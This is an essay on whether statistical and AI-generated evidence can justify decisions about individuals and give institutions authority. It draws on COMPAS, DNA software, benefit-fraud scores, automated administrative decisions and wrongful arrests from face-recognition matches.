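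Chiao also argues that the rule of law requires courts to treat like cases alike, and therefore to compare people on a limited number of features and ignore the rest. But that principle mostly concerns how to treat people once the facts are known. Two people who stole the same amount should get similar sentences, but the first person's theft is no evidence that the second stole anything. This difference mattered in the American case of Charles Shonubi, who was convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips. To estimate the total quantity, prosecutors eventually used average seizures from other couriers at the same airport. An appeal court sent the sentence back because the figures described drug trafficking generally rather than Shonubi's own conduct.

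### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin partly because of a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. He argued that using the score violated his right to an individualised sentence because it described people like him. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court agreed that COMPAS compares an offender with a similar group and doesn't predict what that particular person will do, but upheld the sentence because the judge had other information about Loomis.

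Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, classify the COMPAS score as bare statistical evidence. In Martin Smith's terms, it lacks normic support, meaning that if a man with a high score never reoffends, nothing needs explaining, because some people in every high-risk group never do. They contrast the score with a mother's testimony that her son has been on a downward spiral for years, taking harder drugs and getting into more trouble with the police. If he suddenly stopped, that would need an explanation, such as his having found religion or a stable relationship. So, on their view, a prediction can be individualised.

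The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the mother's forecast also depends on a generalisation about how such spirals usually end, and a program could consider the same facts. Schmidt and colleagues accept that software could individualise predictions in principle. Chiao's point about bail is a problem for them too, since a court that wants to know an offender's risk is asking about probability. The better objection to Loomis's treatment is that he may have served extra time because of what other people did.

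### A fair share of the law's burdens

Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* centres on that objection. Jorgensen argues that treating people as individuals means giving each person a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. It doesn't mean tailoring decisions to them more closely, since a highly personalised sentence can still be unjust. On this view, crimes by people who resemble you don't weaken your claim against bearing extra burdens.

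Jorgensen derives three conditions for using a fact to predict wrongdoing in criminal law. First, people must be able to control the fact, which rules out age, race and, in practice, growing up in a poor neighbourhood. Second, they must be able to find out that the authorities use it, so that they can avoid it or object. Third, if using it imposes burdens that people can't avoid, such as extra searches, the benefits to those same people must outweigh the burdens, so a general fall in crime isn't enough.

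These conditions were meant for criminal law, but they also help in assessing the woman's benefit claim. She could perhaps have kept her old bank account, but she couldn't have known that a new one would count against her. She shares an address because she rents a room, and a poor tenant may have little choice about that. Jorgensen thinks financial fraud is a promising use for prediction, partly because the people it burdens tend to be well off and extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to them. Benefit fraud is also financial, but the extra checks fall on poor people.

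Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, replies that Jorgensen's conditions permit too much. Sabera argues that the right to be treated as an individual protects autonomy, including a person's capacity to reflect on and control their harmful impulses. On this view, predictions should never justify punishment or policing, even when they use facts that people seem to control, because those facts are often products of circumstance. For example, someone from a high-crime area is more likely to have friends with criminal records. The argument is persuasive about punishment, which is supposed to respond to something the person has done, but too strict about policing, because a police force has to decide where to send its officers before it knows where the next crime will be.

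### Traces of a past act

Schmidt and colleagues reach a different conclusion about DNA software. Police arrested Martell Chubbs in 2012 for a 1977 murder after his profile in a national database matched DNA from the scene. No other evidence connected him to the crime. One laboratory estimated a one in 10,000 chance that an unrelated Black person would match. The program TrueAllele later calculated that a match with Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidental match with an unrelated Black person.

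Smith himself thought that a DNA match alone lacked normic support, because a coincidence, however improbable, needs no special explanation. Schmidt and colleagues answer that courts should reason from the match to its best explanation. A single chain of events explains the match if Chubbs left the sample, whereas if he didn't, a stranger left it and also happened to share his profile. They argue that when this coincidence is extreme enough, the second explanation is much worse and a false match would be abnormal. They don't extend this argument to a match that leaves a 5 per cent chance of another source.

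Their argument depends heavily on the software being right. They count about 800,000 Black men living in California in 1977 as possible sources. With TrueAllele's figure, the probability that Chubbs was the source is above 99.9999999999 per cent. With the first laboratory's figure, about 80 other men would be expected to match, and the probability is about 1.2 per cent. The company kept its code secret, which made it harder for the defence to challenge TrueAllele's figure. Chubbs pleaded no contest, so no jury had to decide whether that figure was enough to convict him.

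*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) calls it "too crude" to say that software always gives individualised evidence when it detects a past act and group evidence when it predicts a future one. The paper compares a program that sends police to areas with high recorded crime with one that sends them where cameras have just filmed a crime. The first seems less fair, but it can't be wrong merely because it predicts, since nobody minds if the police expect pickpockets at a busy station.

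Their own test is whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar society without the relevant injustice. A video of a robbery would be, but crime records from a segregated and neglected neighbourhood might not be, if segregation and neglect are why crime is concentrated there. They recommend more caution about policing or punishing people based on evidence that fails the test. A forged tenancy agreement would pass, but the woman's shared address may fail if it predicts fraud mainly because poorer tenants share houses and are checked more often.

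People can also easily confuse the distinction between past and future with the distinction between a trace the act left behind and a circumstance that often accompanies such acts.

| Output | What it concerns | What it mostly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending score | A future act | The person's record and circumstances |
| Fraud score | A past act | Circumstances common in past frauds |
| Face match | A past act | An image of the culprit |
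| AI-text flag | A past act | Patterns in the essay itself |

A fraud score is therefore the wrong kind of evidence for an agency that wants to punish. The woman has already submitted her claim, so the agency is trying to detect whether she lied, but her new account and shared address would be the same either way. Some fraud models also use traces, such as signs of editing in a document, and those parts of a score deserve more weight.

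A face match starts from a real trace, because the culprit's face caused the image. Schmidt and colleagues say face recognition raises issues similar to those raised by DNA software. But a face is far less distinctive than a full DNA profile, and most candidates from a search of millions of photographs may be innocent lookalikes. The match concerns the right event but may be very weak evidence that the matched person took part in it.

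AI-text detectors are harder to classify. If a student had a chatbot write her essay, the chatbot caused the patterns in it, so the detector is examining a possible trace. But an honest student might write in the same regular, predictable way, and her style alone would explain the false flag. A teacher could compare the essay with work the student wrote under supervision. If her usual prose is just as regular, the flag is almost no evidence that she cheated.

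### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A trace helps only if the model uses it. Harry's eye scan shows his own retina, which the disease would have damaged, so Holm is too quick to treat his score as purely statistical. But a model can be given the right image and still rely on features other than signs of the disease. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a model that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays and did very well in tests. Its developers had taken the healthy and infected images from different collections, and the model relied partly on differences between the collections, such as the amount of space above patients' shoulders.

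Vandenburgh argues that such a model may often be right without giving its users knowledge, much like the market share in the blue bus case. An output gives knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that it would still be true in similar situations where the model gives it. One way to test this is to change what the model is supposed to detect while keeping the irrelevant features the same. When DeGrave and colleagues did this by combining healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' images, the model performed worse.

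Safety also depends on where an institution uses the model. Suppose software recognises Covid but confuses it with SARS, a related disease. In a hospital that never sees SARS, its diagnoses may be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct Covid diagnosis is unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS. A text detector could have the same problem if a university used it on students who had learned very formal English.

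Vandenburgh requires a model to withstand only those data changes and attacks that are likely enough to matter where it is used. Similarly, people can know things by looking even though a clever enough trick would fool them. A model may even use an irrelevant feature if doing so never changes its answer.

It is reasonable to require knowledge before an institution treats an output as settling the matter, but an agency doesn't need knowledge to open a file. Robustness doesn't provide that knowledge when a score relies only on a person's circumstances. However carefully the agency tests its fraud model, the woman could easily be an honest tenant in a shared house, so the agency won't *know* that she committed fraud even if she did.

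### When more is at stake

Vandenburgh's condition is equally strict whatever the institution plans to do with the output. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, argue that an AI system should need more evidence to form a "belief" when more depends on it. By "belief" they mean roughly a state in which the system treats a claim as true in its reasoning and actions, and they accept "belief-like state" as an alternative term. Suppose a diagnostic program estimates a 75 per cent chance that one patient has flu and a 75 per cent chance that another has prostate cancer. A review of symptoms may be enough for the flu estimate, but the program should have results from a scan and then a biopsy before it is confident in the cancer estimate. In Ma and Valton's simplified example, these tests leave the cancer estimate at 75 per cent but narrow the range of plausible values around it.

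Ma and Valton admit that this view, known as pragmatic or moral encroachment, is controversial. Its opponents hold that only evidence about whether a claim is true should affect whether to believe it. The threshold formula can avoid this dispute because it lets the stakes affect the decision without changing the probability. If a vendor instead lowered its scores because false accusations are harmful, the scores would no longer be calibrated, and if the agency then raised its threshold for the same reason, the harm would be counted twice.

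The cancer example avoids this problem because the extra tests add to the evidence behind the estimate without changing the number to suit the stakes. An agency can follow the same rule without deciding whether software has beliefs. A 90 per cent score based on an address and a bank account may be enough to ask the woman for documents. The agency should punish her only if the score remains high after someone has read the documents and spoken to her landlord.

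### Do more features make the evidence individual?

Another apparent remedy is to give the model many more facts about each person, so that it compares her only with people who closely resemble her. COMPAS could use up to 137 features, and its maker put its overall accuracy at about 68 per cent in 2016. Jorgensen reports a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which a simple formula with seven facts did about as well, and a rule that used only age and the number of previous convictions did better.

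Even when extra features improve accuracy, the model still assesses each person as a member of a group. Hu (2024) points out in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group, because for any imperfect model one could define a group containing just the people it got wrong. Nobody can identify that group in advance, so the agency can't correct for it. But Hu's point undermines the common claim that a score calibrated for, say, both men and women must "mean the same thing" for each man and woman, since each of them also belongs to other groups for which the score may not be calibrated.

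Chiao fairly replies that if belonging to many groups ruled out inference, nobody could infer anything about anyone. A closer comparison is usually useful, and it may be enough to decide whose file to read first, but adding detail to the comparison does not make it evidence of what the person did.

A single fact of the right kind can make the evidence individualised. Suppose the agency adds her age, her last five addresses and her employment history to the model. The model will compare her with a smaller group, but all those facts could be the same whether or not she lied. The agency then asks her landlord, who confirms that he lets the house by the room and that she pays her own rent. He might be lying or mistaken, and a caseworker has to rely on generalisations about landlords to judge how likely that is. But his answer would be individualised evidence, even if the agency entered it into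 the model as another feature, because he would probably have answered differently if she had invented the tenancy.

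## Can probability give an institution authority to act?

Being right about someone is different from being entitled to decide about them. Suppose a private company builds a more accurate fraud model than the benefits agency's, concludes that the woman with the new bank account invented her tenancy, and writes to tell her to repay the agency £2,000. She can ignore the letter even if the company is right, but if the agency demanded the same money, she would have to pay or appeal, even if the agency was wrong.

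Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority from practical authority. A weather forecaster has theoretical authority because her forecast is a good reason to believe that it will rain. A court has practical authority because its order gives people a duty to do something. A calibrated score can have theoretical authority, but it is much less clear how it could have practical authority. That would require explaining why, among free and equal people, some may hold power over others, which *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) calls the central question about legitimacy.

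### Deferring to a better judge

Accuracy matters a great deal in the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that one party normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first party's directives than by deciding alone. His model is an arbitrator. Two people ask a third to settle their dispute on the merits, and the ruling then replaces their own views of the merits. Arbitration would be pointless if either of them could reopen the question whenever they disagreed with the ruling.

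Raz's test could favour an accurate model over a caseworker. Suppose the model decides 90 of every 100 borderline claims correctly and the caseworker 80, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 26 claims, and the model will be right on 18 of those. A caseworker who overrules the model whenever they disagree will get ten more claims wrong than one who always follows it. Since the caseworker already has a duty to pay the right people, the test seems to require the caseworker to defer.

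Authority doesn't require blind deference. Raz distinguished large mistakes from clear ones. In a long sum, if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though perhaps not by much. A total that is out by thousands may look fine until someone adds everything up again. A caseworker can overrule clear mistakes without redoing the model's work. Some of HMRC's mistakes were clear in this sense. For example, some parents had supposedly travelled abroad with a child before the child was born.

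The test gives a different result if we apply it to the claimant instead of the caseworker. She has a reason not to take money she isn't entitled to, and the agency may well understand the savings rules better than she does. But she already knows whether she invented her tenancy, so the model's accuracy gives it no authority over her on that question. Raz accepted that authority varies from person to person in this way, so that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's view of which drugs are safe.

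Raz can still explain why she should cooperate with the agency. She presumably has good reason to support a system that helps people with their rent, and the system can't work unless somebody makes binding decisions. This gives her a reason to accept the agency's procedure, including some of its mistakes, even if another company has a slightly better model.

### Why the expert isn't automatically the boss

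In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that experts should be in charge because they know best. He accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but anyone can reply to them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Estlund thinks power over people needs a justification that no one with a reasonable point of view would reject, and that claims of superior expertise usually fail this standard. Educated voters, for example, might seem wiser than everyone else but share biases that nobody had detected. It is reasonable to suspect that a fraud model has undetected biases too. An agency that measures its model against its own staff's past decisions is asking claimants to accept a test in which the agency itself supplied the correct answers.

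Estlund still thinks accuracy matters. If a fair procedure were enough, courts could decide cases by tossing a coin. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer, and partly because people who disagree about much else can accept a trial as the way to decide. A vigilante has no such authority, even if he catches the right man.

Canadian judges work under a rule consistent with Estlund's view. In 2024 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, told them that they may not delegate decisions to a clerk or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities", according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*.

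Consent might give an institution authority to act. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) considers two companies that agree to let a fully autonomous AI system settle a construction dispute. Meliniotis argues that the state should hesitate to enforce the result however good the technology becomes, because adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgement. That seems too strict for companies that could have agreed to split the difference or toss a coin. But the woman who needs help with her rent never agreed to anything of the kind, and she can't take her claim to a different agency.

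### Are guessing and deciding incompatible?

Some writers go further, arguing that a system which estimates probabilities can't have decision-making authority at all. *The Incompatibility of Probabilistic Inference and Authority* (2025) argues that such systems can't reliably enforce permissions and refusals, or stop when a required condition hasn't been met. It claims that larger models, better data, explanations and audits can't fix this, because they come after the system has acted. It proposes adding a deterministic layer of explicit rules that determines what is allowed before any action occurs.

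The paper is weak support for its thesis. It is a preprint whose public record lists a US patent application, so it is worth looking for support from someone with less at stake. Its claim about remedies is also not true in general, because an agency can test a model before using it and check each case before acting. HMRC's original payroll check, for example, came before any suspension.

The thesis is also too broad, because it implies that no court has authority. Civil courts decide what more likely happened than not, and juries convict people knowing that they could be mistaken. Determinism does not help by itself either. A program that suspends everyone who scores above 80 per cent is deterministic, and DWP's bank flags follow fixed rules but can still point to people who are fully entitled to their benefits.

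A defender could fairly reply that a judge estimates the facts but doesn't estimate whether the law allows a prison sentence. *Delegation to a Probability Distribution* (Startari, 2026) draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of power-conferring rules, which enable particular people to change others' legal position under particular conditions. A contractor who designs a fraud model and a clerk who presses the button may both help cause a suspension, but that doesn't establish who had the power to order it.

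Authority comes from rules that state which findings permit which actions, and who must make those findings. A statute might allow a benefits officer to suspend rent payments for three weeks if the officer has asked for a tenancy agreement and finds no good reason for the claimant's failure to supply one. The officer's finding will be uncertain, like most findings. A statute could even attach a consequence to the score itself, so that anyone above 90 per cent automatically receives a request for documents, but the authority to send that request would still come from the statute.

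The law already lets software make some decisions. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that claimants in Britain have had certain rights since February 2026 when a significant decision is based solely on automated processing of personal data. They can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Those particular safeguards don't apply where a human is meaningfully involved, even if an AI recommendation strongly influences the outcome.

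Rules of this kind also make it harder to blame the software. In 2025, two staff members from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, pasted descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. DOGE used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. When grant-holders sued, the government claimed that ChatGPT had only provided context. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that a federal court rejected this claim in May 2026 because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. The court also found the cancellations unconstitutional.

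A more plausible form of the incompatibility claim concerns what happens to institutions over time. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, point out that legislatures give agencies power largely because agencies have expertise and can adapt. An agency that hands its judgement to software it doesn't understand gives up the qualities that justified its power. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, reports that the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey extend this to universities and the press, arguing that AI erodes expertise and human connection even when it works as intended. Whether that happens depends on what staff stop learning to do, which can't be settled in advance by reasoning about probability. Calo and Citron don't want to deny agencies the technology.

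### One application, two answers

Startari's main example is an immigration authority that lawfully adopts a generative system to decide applications. The authority runs the system twice on the same applicant's file, with the same law, prompt and settings, and gets "approve" the first time and "reject" the second. Language models can do this because they usually produce text by drawing each word at random from a set of likely ones, so small differences early on can lead to a different conclusion.

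Startari argues that authorising a system doesn't authorise every output it might produce. Let *G* be the model together with its method of selecting outputs and the limits the authority has set. For an application *X*, *G* yields a distribution P(*O* | *X*; *G*) over possible outputs. If these are all differently worded versions of the same approval, the variation is harmless. If they include both approval and rejection, the authority's decision to adopt *G* doesn't explain why whichever output is drawn should count as the state's decision.

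The law sometimes uses chance deliberately, so chance itself isn't the defect. A statute can order a lottery among equally eligible applicants for a limited number of places, but it then specifies who may enter, what they can win and why chance should decide. Nobody decided that this applicant's right to stay should depend on a draw. Startari thinks the authority could fix this with a legal rule for selecting the output, reviewable reasons, or an official who weighs the file and is free to disagree. An official who only clicks "confirm" hasn't given a reason for choosing this answer over the other one.

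Two caseworkers may also disagree about the same file. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, argues that bureaucracies have rules, records and duties to give reasons because individual officials are inconsistent and their reasoning is hard to discern. Software that takes over the bureaucracy's work should meet the same requirements. Startari also cites McCann (2023), who denies that random variation in an algorithm's outputs amounts to discretion. A caseworker with discretion has to weigh considerations, and the applicant can ask what those considerations were.

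The textbook chapter uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between decisions that are arbitrary because they are inconsistent and decisions that are arbitrary because they have no good basis. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is arbitrary only in the second way. Engineers can fix inconsistency quite easily, but doing so does not show that a decision has a good basis. Suppose the immigration system rejects a certain applicant in 40 per cent of runs. If the authority ran it 101 times and took the majority answer, the chance of a rejection would fall to about 2 per cent. The authority could also set the model always to choose the most likely next word, which would make the answer repeatable in principle.

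The variation is still worth measuring because it shows that the answer depends on something other than the application. An authority that sees a 60–40 split should send the file to a person. It should also record every run, because otherwise a biased official could rerun the system until it gave the preferred answer. Legal scholars who want judges to use chatbots to interpret contracts face the same difficulty. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that the methods aren't yet consistent and reproducible enough for judges to use, and that fluent text alone is "an attractive facade with nothing behind it".

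Parliament could formally close Startari's gap by passing a law that made the first output final. The law would authorise the rejection, and the applicant would know whose decision it was, but she would know no more about why she was refused.

### Reasons that other people can challenge

*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that under administrative law, an institution must justify its decision but need not explain what went on inside the decision-maker, whether human or machine. By that standard, the agency could use a model that nobody fully understands, as long as it could defend the suspension on other grounds.

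But chatbots make justifications very easy to produce. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) is about what happens to official reasons now that software can simulate reasoning. An official could ask a chatbot to justify approving an application and then to justify rejecting it, and both answers might read well. The reasons therefore have to hold up when someone checks them. Someone at the authority must be able to say which facts support the rejection, show where those facts came from, and respond when the applicant disputes them.

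Cofone's *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* puts this duty on the institution. Courts and agencies that use AI must still defend their reasoning, even though AI can make that harder. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, civil servants who reviewed flagged families had no information about why the system had flagged them, so they could hardly have defended the inference. Cofone's talk *Three Models of AI Regulation* adds that existing approaches regulate the data trail but not how inferences are made. The woman may be able to correct her address in the agency's files, but if the address is already correct, that right doesn't help her challenge the conclusion that people who share an address are probably frauds.

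*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes a remedy for high-risk inferences. An inference is high-risk if it is used in an important decision and invades privacy, damages someone's reputation or is hard to verify. Before using one, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person it concerns could then challenge it if it seemed unreasonable.

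The first of those demands requires a justification that an accuracy test can't provide. Even if shared addresses predict fraud well, the agency would have to argue openly that it is acceptable to count a shared address against people who rent a room because they are poor. The proposal leaves open how good the statistics must be, so somebody still has to choose a threshold.

A claimant can dispute her own case, but she has little reason or means to contest a policy that spreads small burdens over thousands of people. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations should help the public scrutinise the officials and experts who run these systems, because explaining results to people one at a time leaves them dependent on those experts.

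### No certificate, no verdict

The strictest of these proposals would limit what an AI system may state. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, argues that in high-stakes matters a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined" and give a reason. Jülich draws on the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement isn't true or false until someone has a proof or a refutation. For Jülich, though, "Undetermined" means only that the system isn't yet entitled to say whether the woman committed fraud. It isn't a third kind of truth, because either she did or she didn't.

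A certificate has two parts. One is technical and shows that the system's calculation really does support its output. Suppose the threshold is τ and a checkable method proves that the true value of the model's score lies between *ℓ* and *u*. The rule is then

- assert if *ℓ* ≥ τ,
- deny if *u* < τ,
- answer "Undetermined" otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.80, a score range of 0.84 to 0.93 permits an assertion, but a range of 0.76 to 0.93 doesn't, even though most of it is above the threshold. The other part of the certificate, which is public, cites records, shows where they came from and what they cover, and gives people a way to challenge them.

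Many systems already decline to answer when their confidence falls below a cut-off. An operator can move that cut-off, perhaps from 90 to 80 per cent when the backlog grows. Jülich's rule instead requires a certificate, so a model that is 99 per cent confident must still answer "Undetermined" if it has none. A simple lookup in an authenticated register can justify an assertion without any confidence score. If the rule had applied to the casework chatbot that called a tenancy agreement forged, the chatbot would have needed something checkable to support that claim, such as a document record showing that someone had altered the dates.

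Jülich's claim that "Undetermined" is not a tunable option is only partly true, because whoever deploys the system still chooses its scope, how long it may search for proof and the standard of evidence. Jülich concedes that a vendor could manipulate the number of abstentions by changing these settings. The paper recommends that the operator fix them in advance and that outsiders audit them.

The technical half also provides less protection than it seems to. A proof that the fraud model's score is between 0.89 and 0.91 shows what the model computed, but the proof can be correct even if the woman is innocent. For large language models, such strict bounds are usually too wide to be useful, so Jülich allows statistical guarantees instead. These apply to groups of cases, which brings back the problem of deciding which group she belongs to. Most of the protection would have to come from the public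 half, which would contain the individualised evidence.

The rule could require many caseworkers. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications a month and its system can't certify 3,000 of them. At 40 minutes each, those cases would take 2,000 hours, or about 13 full-time caseworkers. With only five, the backlog would grow by almost 1,900 cases a month. The undecided cases would probably include many people with informal tenancies or missing papers, because certificates depend on records.

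The agency would also have to decide what happens to people while their cases are "Undetermined". If the woman is already receiving rent money, the natural default is to keep paying her. If she is a new applicant, leaving her case open means paying her nothing, which after a month may be as bad as a refusal. Courts have long handled this problem by putting the burden of proof on one side, so a criminal charge fails if the evidence is inconclusive. Jülich's rule works well for penalties for the same reason, but it works badly in emergencies, because a company that can't determine whether a user is planning a killing still has to decide whether to call the police.

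### Could AI make institutions easier to challenge?

Most of these proposals treat AI as a threat to public reasoning. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, replies that official reasoning was hard to follow long before AI. Modern governments need experts, but courts and voters can't easily check what experts do, so American law has added records, disclosures and procedures until the system itself became hard to understand. For example, the US government recently took three years to change one number, its limit for fine-particle pollution. It had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

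Caputo thinks AI could make such decisions easier to examine by putting technical material into plain language and finding the assumptions a conclusion depends on. Agencies would use it to handle claims, and the courts, legislators and citizens who oversee them would use it to question the results. An adviser helping the woman might use it to search thousands of past decisions for other tenants in shared houses, which no adviser could do by hand.

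To make this work, Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on every AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update to a model in effect changed the rule it applies, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. Courts would also defer to agencies because they had properly audited their systems, not because of their expertise.

The economist James Broughel doubts that agencies would use the technology this way. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), he argues that if their incentives stay the same, AI may make their justifications look better without improving their decisions. Caputo accepts that the incentives matter. Arguments that are easier to write also create work for whoever has to read them, so a claimant who can write an excellent appeal in ten minutes may still wait a year for a decision. Boughey (2026),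 in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

Even so, Caputo has the stronger argument about oversight. Officials can already produce long, unhelpful justifications without AI, and the people who receive them currently have far less help in scrutinizing them.

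Deferring to an audit is riskier when a decision concerns one person. An audit can establish that 95 of every 100 suspensions were correct, and a court could sensibly rely on that when someone challenges the whole system. If a woman argues that her own suspension was wrong, the audit cannot show whether she is right, and the court should look at her tenancy agreement.

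## Can an AI match justify an arrest or a conviction?

When police arrest the wrong person on a face match, a court often examines the evidence only after that person has been jailed. Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lives in Nebraska, spent 15 days in custody in January 2025 because a detective in Kentucky had accepted a match. He sued, and in November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith let the case go ahead.

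*Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, in the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial, describes the ruling, *Osorio v. Kilmer*, in detail. In August 2024 a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier refused because she thought his driving licence looked fake, and cameras recorded his face clearly. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the footage through face-recognition software, which returned a mugshot of Osorio and a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer decided that the profile was also Osorio's, for reasons that aren't on record. Judging by the photographs filed with the lawsuit, Osorio and the suspect looked little alike, apart from both being Black men with facial hair.

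Kilmer then signed a criminal complaint stating that he had found the mugshot using investigative tools and that it matched the video. He didn't mention face recognition. Police in Florida arrested Osorio on the resulting warrant and sent him to Kentucky, where a grand jury indicted him. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2025, after Osorio proved he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

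An arrest in the United States requires probable cause. The Supreme Court says it is "not possible" to define the term, as Crespo notes in *Probable Cause Pluralism*, and tells judges to apply common sense to all the circumstances. Judge Meredith ruled that a detective may not leave the judgement of probable cause to AI, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

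Kilmer cited an earlier case in which an arrest was lawful even though the officer had failed to verify information. Meredith replied that nobody in that case had accused the officer of misleading a judge, and that the information came from an FBI file. He considered failing to check the FBI's work materially different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI match. An FBI file can itself contain a face match, so the distinction makes most sense as a point about track records. An officer usually has some reason to think that an FBI record is reliable and can find out who compiled it, but nothing in Osorio's allegations suggests that Kilmer knew how often his software was right.

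Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law, arguing that no earlier case had declared it unconstitutional to rely on face recognition alone. Meredith thought that general precedents against unreliable evidence and recklessly false statements were enough, and that the violation was obvious anyway. He imagined a detective who walks down the street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by. When it answers yes, the detective requests a warrant and credits "investigative tools". Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy but thought that trusting either without question was much the same in principle.

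The comparison understates the software's value as evidence. A yes from the toy doesn't change the probability of guilt, while a face match can raise it from one in millions to one in ten or better. The comparison works better as a criticism of the detective, who allegedly had no idea how strong his match was as evidence and didn't try to find out.

The ruling is also limited. At this early stage, Meredith had to take Osorio's allegations as true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still get immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges. Other federal judges don't have to follow the decision. Much of it also concerns concealment. A warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim of false arrest, but Osorio overcame that obstacle by alleging that Kilmer misled the judge who issued it. If a detective told a judge that a face match was the only evidence, and the judge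 signed the warrant anyway, the detective would be much harder to sue.

### One match, two police departments

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who lost her home while in jail, is suing over a face recognition match that two police departments reportedly treated differently. In the spring of 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police ran the photograph on one of the cards through Clearview AI, which searches billions of images collected from the internet, and the search returned Lipps as a match. According to the lawsuit, as retold in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*, West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. One of their captains called face recognition "close to a last-ditch effort". Fargo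 police, however, obtained a warrant.

Lipps alleges that the Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, never looked at her financial or travel records, which showed that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. He also allegedly ignored a tattoo on her neck that the thief didn't have. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail, and then more time in custody in North Dakota, before prosecutors dismissed all eight charges on 24 December. By then she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

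In March 2026, Fargo officials admitted investigative errors, but they deny breaking the law. In their answer to the lawsuit, reported in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city and Heck deny that he failed to investigate further or presented the match as a positive identification. They concede that the department had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training in it.

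The threshold formula readily supports West Fargo's caution. The known thefts had stopped by the end of May, so a week spent on bank records would have done the investigation little harm, while a mistaken arrest meant jail in one state and extradition to another. American law nominally requires the same standard, probable cause, for searching a car and for an arrest like this one. *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine* (Abelson 2025) argues that the Supreme Court nevertheless considers how intrusive the police action is, without admitting it. If that is right, a match might justify a search but be too weak to justify an arrest, which is roughly what the formula implies.

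### When the match outweighs a driving licence

Police in Reno, Nevada, explained away evidence that was better than a face-recognition match. In September 2023 a casino's system matched Jason Killinger, a truck driver, with a man it had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several forms of identification in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* recounts that Officer Richard Jager phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Jager himself theorised that Killinger had conspired with somebody at the state's motor vehicle department.

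Once Jager assumed the match was correct, he treated the best evidence of Killinger's innocence as evidence of a second crime. Jager's sergeant used an arrest to find out whether there were grounds to arrest Killinger. Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody, four of them in handcuffs, according to International Business Times UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*.

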